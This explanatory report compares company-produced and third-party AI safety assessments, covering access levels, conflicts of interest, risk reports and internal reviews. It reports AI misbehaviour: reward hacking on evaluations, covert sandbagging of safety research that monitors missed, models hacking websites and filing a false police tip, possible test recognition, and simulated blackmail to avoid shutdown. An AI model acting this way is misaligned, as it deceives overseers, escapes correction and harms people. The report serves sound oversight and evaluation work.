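# The credibility of company-produced and third-party AI safety assessments

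## What are the two kinds of assessment, and how do they differ?

An AI safety assessment examines how much harm an artificial intelligence system could do and how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, assess their own products and publish accounts of the results. Outside bodies, such as nonprofits and government institutes, assess some of the same products. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records, for example, therefore has the company's statements and some outsiders' findings to go on.

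Company and third-party assessments have opposite weaknesses. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can draw on inside knowledge of its system but lacks the credibility of an assessor with no conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a stake in the result that could bias what an assessor looks for, concludes or publishes. A third-party assessor, which neither built the system nor belongs to the company that did, may have no such stake, but it often lacks the access it needs to judge the risk.

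The company also controls the access that outside assessors lack, and it sets the terms of their assessments. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside assessments of the leading developers typically happen when a developer opts in or commissions and pays for the work.

A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates the problem on a small scale. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. It later acknowledged that the training data had also included the public test set, and added that its reported scores came from a separate, semi-private set on which it had not trained. Someone querying the finished model would have struggled to discover this. Anthropic could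 correct the error because it knew its own training data, but readers have to take its word for the correction, as they did for the original statement.

Readers can judge an assessment better if they consider separately what the assessor was able to find out and whether they can trust that the assessor reported it. Access determines what the assessor can find out, while conflicts of interest and publication contracts affect how much of it reaches readers.

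### First, second and third parties

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from product testing and certification, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) gives their standard definitions. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides what is being assessed. For AI, this is the company-produced assessment, a statement about a system's safety written by the company that built it. A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as a hospital that runs its own trial before signing a contract. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

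Few organisations can do rigorous third-party work on the most capable models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the AI developers' industry association. The main ones are:

- METR, a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) are on track to lose control of them.
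- Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews the risk of models helping someone to make biological weapons.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before their release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart within the Department of Commerce.

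Pre-release testing by the two government institutes has turned up safety problems that developers then fixed, as Brundage and colleagues note.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

An assessor of any party may do several different things, and people often use the words for them loosely.

Evaluation is the broadest term, covering any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) reported on tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more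 than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a case in which a developer reports that its model falls just short of a threshold for dangerous ability in autonomous AI research, and an outsider verifies the claim by re-running the tests behind it. Repeating the tests can expose errors in the original testing, or a result that changes when someone rewords the prompt slightly. But verification is only as informative as the claim being checked. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says it thought about safety before deploying a system, which could be true but give a buyer almost no information.

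An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance about claims or compliance. It needs a standard to check against, which may be the company's own policies, the law or good practice in the industry. An early example is METR's review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, each a stated degree of confidence tied to the access and effort behind an audit, and they count METR's review among the first audits to reach the lowest level. For that review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This was much more access than a test of the model alone would have required.

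### The documents a reader will meet

A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, abilities and safeguards. Many system cards also mention work by outsiders, but they are still company-produced assessments because the company writes the text and decides what to include. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, and that details of method are often missing. A buyer who reads that "external experts" tested a model may have no way to ask those experts what they found.

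A risk report goes further than a system card because the company must argue from evidence to a judgement of how much risk its models pose. Outsiders can then examine the reasoning as well as the data. Anthropic's report of February 2026, for instance, had a section on the catastrophic risk that could arise if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automated research and development, and METR (2026) published a review of that section alone. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. It accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but objected to some of the analysis behind it.

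The most formal of these documents is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It might open with the claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop biological weapons, followed by the test results that support the claim, the assumptions behind them and the conditions under which the claim holds. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a reviewer checks the links in such an argument for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. A safety case for one use gives no assurance about another, because a model that is safe enough for drafting letters may not be safe enough for running laboratory equipment.

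### How far in an assessor can see

With black-box access, an assessor can use a model only through its inputs and outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access also includes some of the model's internals. White-box access lets the assessor see and modify all of them, including the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often get limited information and little time as well.

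METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of grey-box access. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and supplied a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. The chain of thought can reveal things that the final answer doesn't, such as reasoning about the test environment, which METR observed. Removing the guardrails lets the assessor tell whether a model is unable to answer a dangerous question or is only declining to.

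All three terms describe access to the model, which is only part of what an assessor needs. A company's internal deployment (its own use of its models, including unreleased ones) can cause harm that no test of a public product would reveal. To judge that risk, an assessor needs information about the company, such as logs, incident reports, minutes of board meetings and conversations with staff. An assessor can have complete access to a model without any of this information. For example, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them in detail, but the weights don't show what DeepSeek's own tests found or how its staff use the models.

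### Two scales

Most assessments can therefore be rated on how much the assessor sees and how independent it is of the company. These ratings can differ widely even between assessments by the same organization. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations, twelve done in partnership with a developer and three with no company involvement. Those three all covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and one also covered the Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published in October 2026, describes two more recent arrangements, both at Anthropic. Six METR employees now work there as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of the company's staff, while SecureBio has a much narrower role.

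| Assessment | How much the assessor sees | How free the assessor is of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 | Potentially everything the company knows | Not free: the company is the assessor |
| METR's evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 | The published model, without the developer's internal records | The developer had no part in it |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw reasoning, a version without guardrails, reports of some internal incidents | A separate body, but OpenAI had to approve the text |
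| SecureBio's review of one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (Reuters) | Material for a narrow investigation of chemical and biological weapons risk | A separate body, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| METR's embedded work at Anthropic (Reuters) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions |

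No arrangement in the table gives the assessor both full access and full freedom. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest, but Anthropic chose the evaluator and kept a redaction right, which is the contractual power to remove information from an assessor's published report.

The scale of freedom also combines kinds of independence that don't always occur together. METR is funded by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, although it does use free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. It is fairly independent of OpenAI financially, but it was much less independent in what it could publish about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

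### What "third-party" leaves open

METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The evaluation was a third-party assessment in the ordinary sense, but a reader who relied on that label alone would have found it more reassuring than METR thought justified.

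Labels such as "third-party" describe how an assessor is related to a provider and a user. ISO/IEC separately define independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can have one without the other; for example, a researcher who is independent of a company may still want it to fail. Third parties are usually defined as having no interest in the sale between provider and buyer, but Merkel (2021) adds in *Self Declaration and Attestation*, a presentation for the US standards agency NIST, that they do have a financial interest in the assessment itself.

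An assessor from a separate organisation does not always count as a third party. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who performs an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. This matters for AI because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, one of the three purposes for which developers bring in outsiders is to add expertise or staff to their own assessments. The other two are to confirm the developer's results and to test its claims by different methods. A specialist firm that designs a test to a developer's order and under its direction would be closer to a first party than to a third, even if the system card describes it as a third party.

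The AI field uses "second party" and "third party" even more loosely. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) counts the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of invited testers as second parties, and reserves "third party" for users, journalists and researchers who report flaws after release. Brundage and colleagues cite the institute's work as third-party assessment. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* treats government as a fourth kind of assessor with its own role. These differences are mostly harmless if a buyer comparing two documents checks who did the work before assuming that the terms mean the same thing in both.

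Whether an assessment is labeled first-party or third-party also doesn't indicate the assessor's skill. In established industries, assessors show competence through accreditation. Standards Portal, a reference site of the American National Standards Institute, describes accreditation as a formal demonstration that a body can carry out specific assessment tasks. In-house laboratories can be accredited too, and Merkel lists testing by an accredited first-party body among the ways to strengthen a supplier's own declaration. A good company laboratory may therefore have better credentials than a careless outside assessor. Kalkar and colleagues describe accreditation bodies for AI evaluators as nascent. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that, without technical standards for testing the most capable models, assessors designed their studies so differently that their results were hard to compare.

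## Why is a company's own assessment informed but hard to believe?

The danger an AI model poses depends partly on things outside the model, such as how the company trained it, who can use it with the safeguards off, what work it does inside the company and what has already gone wrong. The best reason to read companies' assessments is that companies hold most of this information.

### What only the company can see

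Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, is a good example of what inside information can add. In it Anthropic estimated three catastrophic risks: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is roughly one whose workings, visible or hidden, push it towards conduct that a well-informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the model's intended principles. Much of the evidence came from sources that an ordinary user cannot reach. The main kinds of inside information, and the questions about risk that they help to answer, are these:

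- Unreleased models: how dangerous is the company's most capable system, which may not be the one on sale? According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report covered an internal "Model 2" that Anthropic had no plans to release. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, two of its other models.
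- Versions without safeguards: what could the model do for someone who got past its protections? Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, had no access to such versions when they compared four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry. They had to use a proxy, a set of questions mild enough not to set off the safety filters.
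- Training data and training records: is a good test score genuine, and did training teach the model anything harmful? In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company gave a section to what it had learned from monitoring the model's training.
- Incident logs and usage records: have people tried to misuse the model, and did the safeguards work? Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a request that Anthropic's systems blocked, for help with a grant application to study changes to the chikungunya virus that affect how it spreads. An outsider could test whether Claude refuses such requests, but could not find out that someone had made one.
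- Internal deployment: what could a misaligned model damage inside the company, and would anyone notice? Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, as The Next Web reports, so a model that planted flaws there could do lasting harm.
- Planned releases: what will the public be using next, and is it ready? OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did badly in internal alignment tests, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the company offers it to them.

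An outsider who tested Anthropic's public products would have missed the most serious failure in the August report, which happened on the platforms where paid contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web, the classifiers, or filters, that block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters on the public product could still have been working as Anthropic described. About 50,000 people had access to the contractor platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached Anthropic's review systems. The company judged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors that supplied the contractors.

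The Frontier Model Forum argues that third-party assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them, because internal teams know the system and its development in depth. It adds that even repeating a company's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and sometimes infrastructure that the company cannot securely share. The Forum is the developers' own association and has an interest in this conclusion, but the contractor case supports it. Outside reviewers often have to start from the company's account. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

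Inside access has limits too. The filters were off for eleven months before Anthropic noticed. Some questions are also hard for anyone to answer at present. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. If the models behave differently when they recognise a test, both the company's private test results and everyone else's are less useful.

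### How a stake in the answer affects the tests

A bad result can be expensive for the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the 2024 version, the company committed to upgrading its safeguards when a model reached certain thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). Such upgrades cost money and can delay a product. Mint reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to want reassuring results.

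A company's stake in the result can bias its assessment even if nobody lies. Staff make many judgement calls in the process, and those who hope for a particular answer can make each call in good faith and still lean towards that answer.

Anthropic acknowledged in November 2026 that test results can change with small decisions, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how the answer options are arranged (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). It gave the example of conversations about suicide, where a model that refuses every question would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a person who needed help. If several test designs are defensible and a team has seen early results from each, it is easy to prefer the one that the model passes.

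Companies also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Readers need both results, because tests without safeguards measure what information the model can provide, while tests with them measure whether it refuses to help, including when someone tries to bypass the safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported either tests of a "low-refusal" version of their model or evidence of how well the finished model's safeguards worked, but not both. OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only the first for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only the second for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

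The FAR.AI team then ran its own small comparison to see what a reader could miss. On the chemistry questions, GPT-4o and o1 scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. When the team rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three models with fewer than 15%. GPT-4o and o1 would therefore have looked alike if a company had reported only knowledge. Reporting only refusals would have made o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed. The models are now old and the chemistry questions were only a proxy, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but the reasoning still applies to any system card that reports only one kind of result.

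Some internal evidence comes from employee surveys. As part of its case on automated research, Anthropic asks its staff about their use of its models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but recommended that it change how it framed the surveys, ask more people and offer finer response options.

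### How hard the company looks

Many reassuring statements about AI safety are reports that testers found no problem. Meta, for example, wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with its Llama 3.1 model. Bowen and colleagues criticised the statement as vague. Without details of the tests, a reader cannot tell whether the search was thorough or brief.

A model looks safer when its developer puts too little effort into elicitation, the work of getting the model to perform at its best. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's abilities to be low. But a developer has more incentive to check for mistakes when a model does alarmingly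 well on a test of dangerous skills than when it does badly, because after a poor result the team can move on to the next test.

The same problem affects the search for incidents. In 2026, Claude models that Anthropic was testing for hacking skills broke into real websites. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, published a letter to Anthropic with a timeline based on the company's own account. The earliest incident occurred in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to thezvi, the model had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the evaluation concerned, with three break-ins. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model, and he asks whether the company can be so sure of that after these incidents.

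In October 2026, Fortune reported a smaller case, in which Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. In both cases Anthropic was slow to find out what its own models had done, though neither delay is evidence that the company hid anything.

### Thresholds, wording and conclusions

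Each company sets the thresholds it uses to turn test results into decisions. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. In May 2026, the company changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic then wrote in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. The same models might have met the old one.

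Anthropic said the new threshold better tracks the threat it is worried about, which may well be true. The blogger thezvi accepts the substitution of scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing is harmless, though he doesn't object to every loosening of a rule. Companies make such commitments in advance because they will be tempted to find excuses when a release is close.

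A company can change smaller rules in the same way. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes testing worse. Most engineers would probably agree, but the change also made the rule easier to satisfy.

A company often states its final verdict as an adjective. Anthropic's August report rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating because of uncertainty after the hacking incidents. Senior people had argued on both sides, according to The Next Web. Anthropic chose the less flattering word, but a reader cannot recalculate the rating from the test scores, and a company under more pressure could have chosen the other word on the same evidence. In February,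 when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automated AI research, it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

A conclusion can also go further than the results behind it. The misalignment section of the August report depends heavily on the claim that current models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose. The evidence is that models did badly when the company tested them for skills such as hidden reasoning and disguised actions. But a model good at deception might recognise the test and do badly deliberately. Anthropic listed the possibility of stronger covert capabilities as a limitation and accepted that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true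 for now but doubts the value of the evidence. He complains that at several points Anthropic concedes a version of his objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

His criticism is one reader's judgement of one document, and he agrees with the overall rating of "low". It is more useful for showing where such documents are weak. The results may be accurate and the conclusion plausible even when the argument connecting them is thin, and a reader who reads only the summary will not see this.

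### Omission and timing

A company can leave something out of its assessment unintentionally. When Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, the biological filters were still off on the contractor platforms. The company later wrote that it had not considered those platforms as a possible source of risk. It has since corrected its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Readers of the original report could not have known that the analysis left out a large group of users.

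Other gaps are deliberate. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version of the August report, although an internal reviewer considered that incident among the most informative about how well aligned the company's models are. Companies can have good reasons for redactions, such as security or customer privacy, but the public cannot check whether those reasons apply. Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had been unwilling to give members of Congress information they requested about the hacking incidents.

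A report can also leave risks out of its scope. thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the three main risks in the August report. Anthropic had cited incidents in cybersecurity tests as its reason for raising the misalignment rating.

An assessment is less useful to readers when its evidence arrives late or is old. Bowen and colleagues report that OpenAI released its research tool Deep Research with a statement that the underlying model was a "medium" risk, and promised a system card with the evaluations later. People who adopted the product at launch therefore had the rating without the evidence for it. Anthropic's August report included its evidence but covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication. thezvi writes that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

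### Pressure on the people who write the reports

Safety staff make or review most of these choices, and their employer usually has a launch date in mind. David Robinson is the best-placed witness so far to the pressure this creates. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. He resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

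Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. He described an approach to safety that starts from optimism about solving problems as they arise. In a passage that thezvi reproduces, he says that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. He wanted AI companies to work more like those industries, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

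OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. But Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices that had been adequate for the models of 2025 no longer were. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and learning from the problems as a massive success.

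The essay is strong evidence about the conditions in which OpenAI's staff wrote its system cards, because Robinson knew those conditions first-hand and a colleague who stayed agreed with much of what he wrote. It is weaker evidence about any particular test result. An optimistic and rushed team may stop looking for problems too early or accept a weak argument, but the numbers it reports can still be accurate. Robinson also had an interest in being heard. Voice of Sikkim reports that he had hired a public relations firm, though he maintained that the decision to speak out was his alone.

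There had been similar departures before his. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. He gave no specific reason, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his remark that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Resignation letters are a biased sample, since employees who are satisfied with their company's safety work seldom publish essays about it. Still, they suggest that the pressure is not confined to one company or one year.

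Staff who stay may find it harder to object. Days before Robinson's essay appeared, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make colleagues more cautious about raising concerns. Anthropic has a policy that protects employees from retaliation when they report possible breaches of its safety rules, and in 2026 it added a way for them to make informal inquiries first. Such a policy makes it safer to report a broken rule, but is less help to an employee who thinks a sentence in a draft is too optimistic.

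### When companies publish bad news about themselves

Companies fairly often publish results that embarrass them, so their self-assessments are not only advertising. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. This was damaging to admit because it casts doubt on both the model and the system meant to catch such behaviour.

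Anthropic's account of the missing filters belongs in the same category, as does its correction of the February rating. The company also disclosed that contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks of that access, one of the models, Mythos Preview, ran without the biological filters. On Anthropic's research site, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which advanced models covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. In experimental scenarios from earlier work in the same series, which also tested Anthropic's own models, AI models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

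A statement that hurts the company is easier to believe than one that benefits it, but that doesn't make the rest of the document credible. Readers have good reason to believe Anthropic's admission that the filters had been off. Its conclusion that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk serves its own interests and needs checking. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message that people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a sensible way to search 133 million exchanges, but it depends on a Claude model having flagged the right ones.

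Disclosure can also benefit a company by building its reputation for candour. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. Some incidents would probably have come out anyway, because the owner of a hacked website or a police department already has part of the evidence. A company that discloses a small failure may still be withholding a larger one. thezvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports and now welcomes them, provided the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

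A developer that never looked for gaps in its safeguards would have none to disclose, and would appear safer on paper. It would therefore be a mistake for anyone comparing suppliers to choose the company that admits the fewest failures. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards.

### Internal review teams

Companies can reduce bias by asking employees who did not write an assessment to criticise it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the argument through several rounds of revision and saw evidence that was not in the report. The team endorsed the overall level of risk but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence, and Anthropic published the team's review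 alongside the report. The report credits the drafting process, this review and a second one by METR with substantial changes to its analysis of how sabotage might happen, and with changes in how Anthropic trains its models.

Internal reviewers can also check what the public cannot see. For the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic gave its stress-testing team the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. This partly addresses the worry about omissions, provided reviewers feel free to object and readers learn when they do.

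In August 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything. The 24-minute review began by acknowledging that a Claude model was assessing a judgement about Claude models, and it described the section as largely faithful. It also objected that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of the incident it had removed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. Anthropic published the report on schedule and included the criticisms.

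These reviews help a company learn more about its own models. They do less to assure readers that the company has reported what it found, because the reviewers work for the same company as the authors and often share their assumptions. If Robinson is right that OpenAI's staff included few people from older safety-critical industries, a second team drawn from that staff might miss the same things as the first. The authors can also reject the reviewers' advice. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern in the two reviews of their report, and they published before everyone agreed. Readers know about that disagreement only because Anthropic released the reviews.

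Management can bypass an internal safety body. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an investigation in The Atlantic, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI's board had discovered a breach of the rules of the company's internal Deployment Safety Board before it briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. According to the article, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency".

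Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The trust did not request a review of the August report.

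## What do outside assessors miss when their access is limited?

An outside assessor can judge a company's promises from its documents alone, but needs deeper access to judge what its models can do, and still deeper access to judge how its staff use them.

### What public documents can show

Anyone can read a company's published safety policies, and two nonprofits rate companies largely on what is in them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI on their safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and handling catastrophic risks. The paper used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored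 lowest with 8%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

Careful readers can catch a company weakening its promises. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking skills. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds.

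Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, which describe intentions. They could see whether a commitment was present, but not whether the company kept it or whether the process behind it was any good. For example, xAI had promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company that does more than it writes down would get too low a score. The team also disclosed a conflict of interest, as SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the company it ranked third.

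The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from safety benchmarks to whistleblowing policies. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

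The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure. Some of its indicators have little to do with the safety of a product. For example, it rates companies on whether they completed its survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. The index lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies under "independent review of safety evaluations". That row covers only their flagship models, so it does not include METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

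The two ratings also overlap, because the institute's experts use SaferAI's indicators and evidence when they grade frameworks. Anthropic ranks first in both, but that doesn't give a buyer two fully independent opinions.

### What testing the model can show

An assessor who queries the public product needs only one clear example to establish that a model does something harmful. Failing to find one proves much less. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The assessor also cannot easily tell whether a model that gives no dangerous answer lacks the knowledge or is held back by its safeguards.

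Giving assessors early access to a model allows the company time to fix problems before release. But the findings apply only to the version tested, and the company may keep training the model afterwards. OpenAI reduces this problem by giving assessors both early versions and final release candidates. Assessors can also compare a statistical signature of the released model with that of the one they tested.

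Companies can remove safeguards for testing in two ways. They can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, but the model may still refuse requests because it was trained to. Or they can supply a "helpful-only" version, which never had that training. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind gave testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro a model with the filters off, while OpenAI and Meta supplied helpful-only versions. A helpful-only version better shows what someone could get from the model after defeating its protections, provided the tester knows how to elicit the model's abilities.

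An assessor needs the product with its safeguards in place, and preferably details of how they work, to judge those safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of the monitoring models.

An assessor who can read a model's chain of thought can often see why the model gave an answer and whether it cheated, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence, because a model may not write out every step and training can teach it to write reasoning that people like to see. The institute's list of training issues from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 includes a bug involving supervision of the model's chain of thought. An assessor who had only the reasoning could not discover such a bug.

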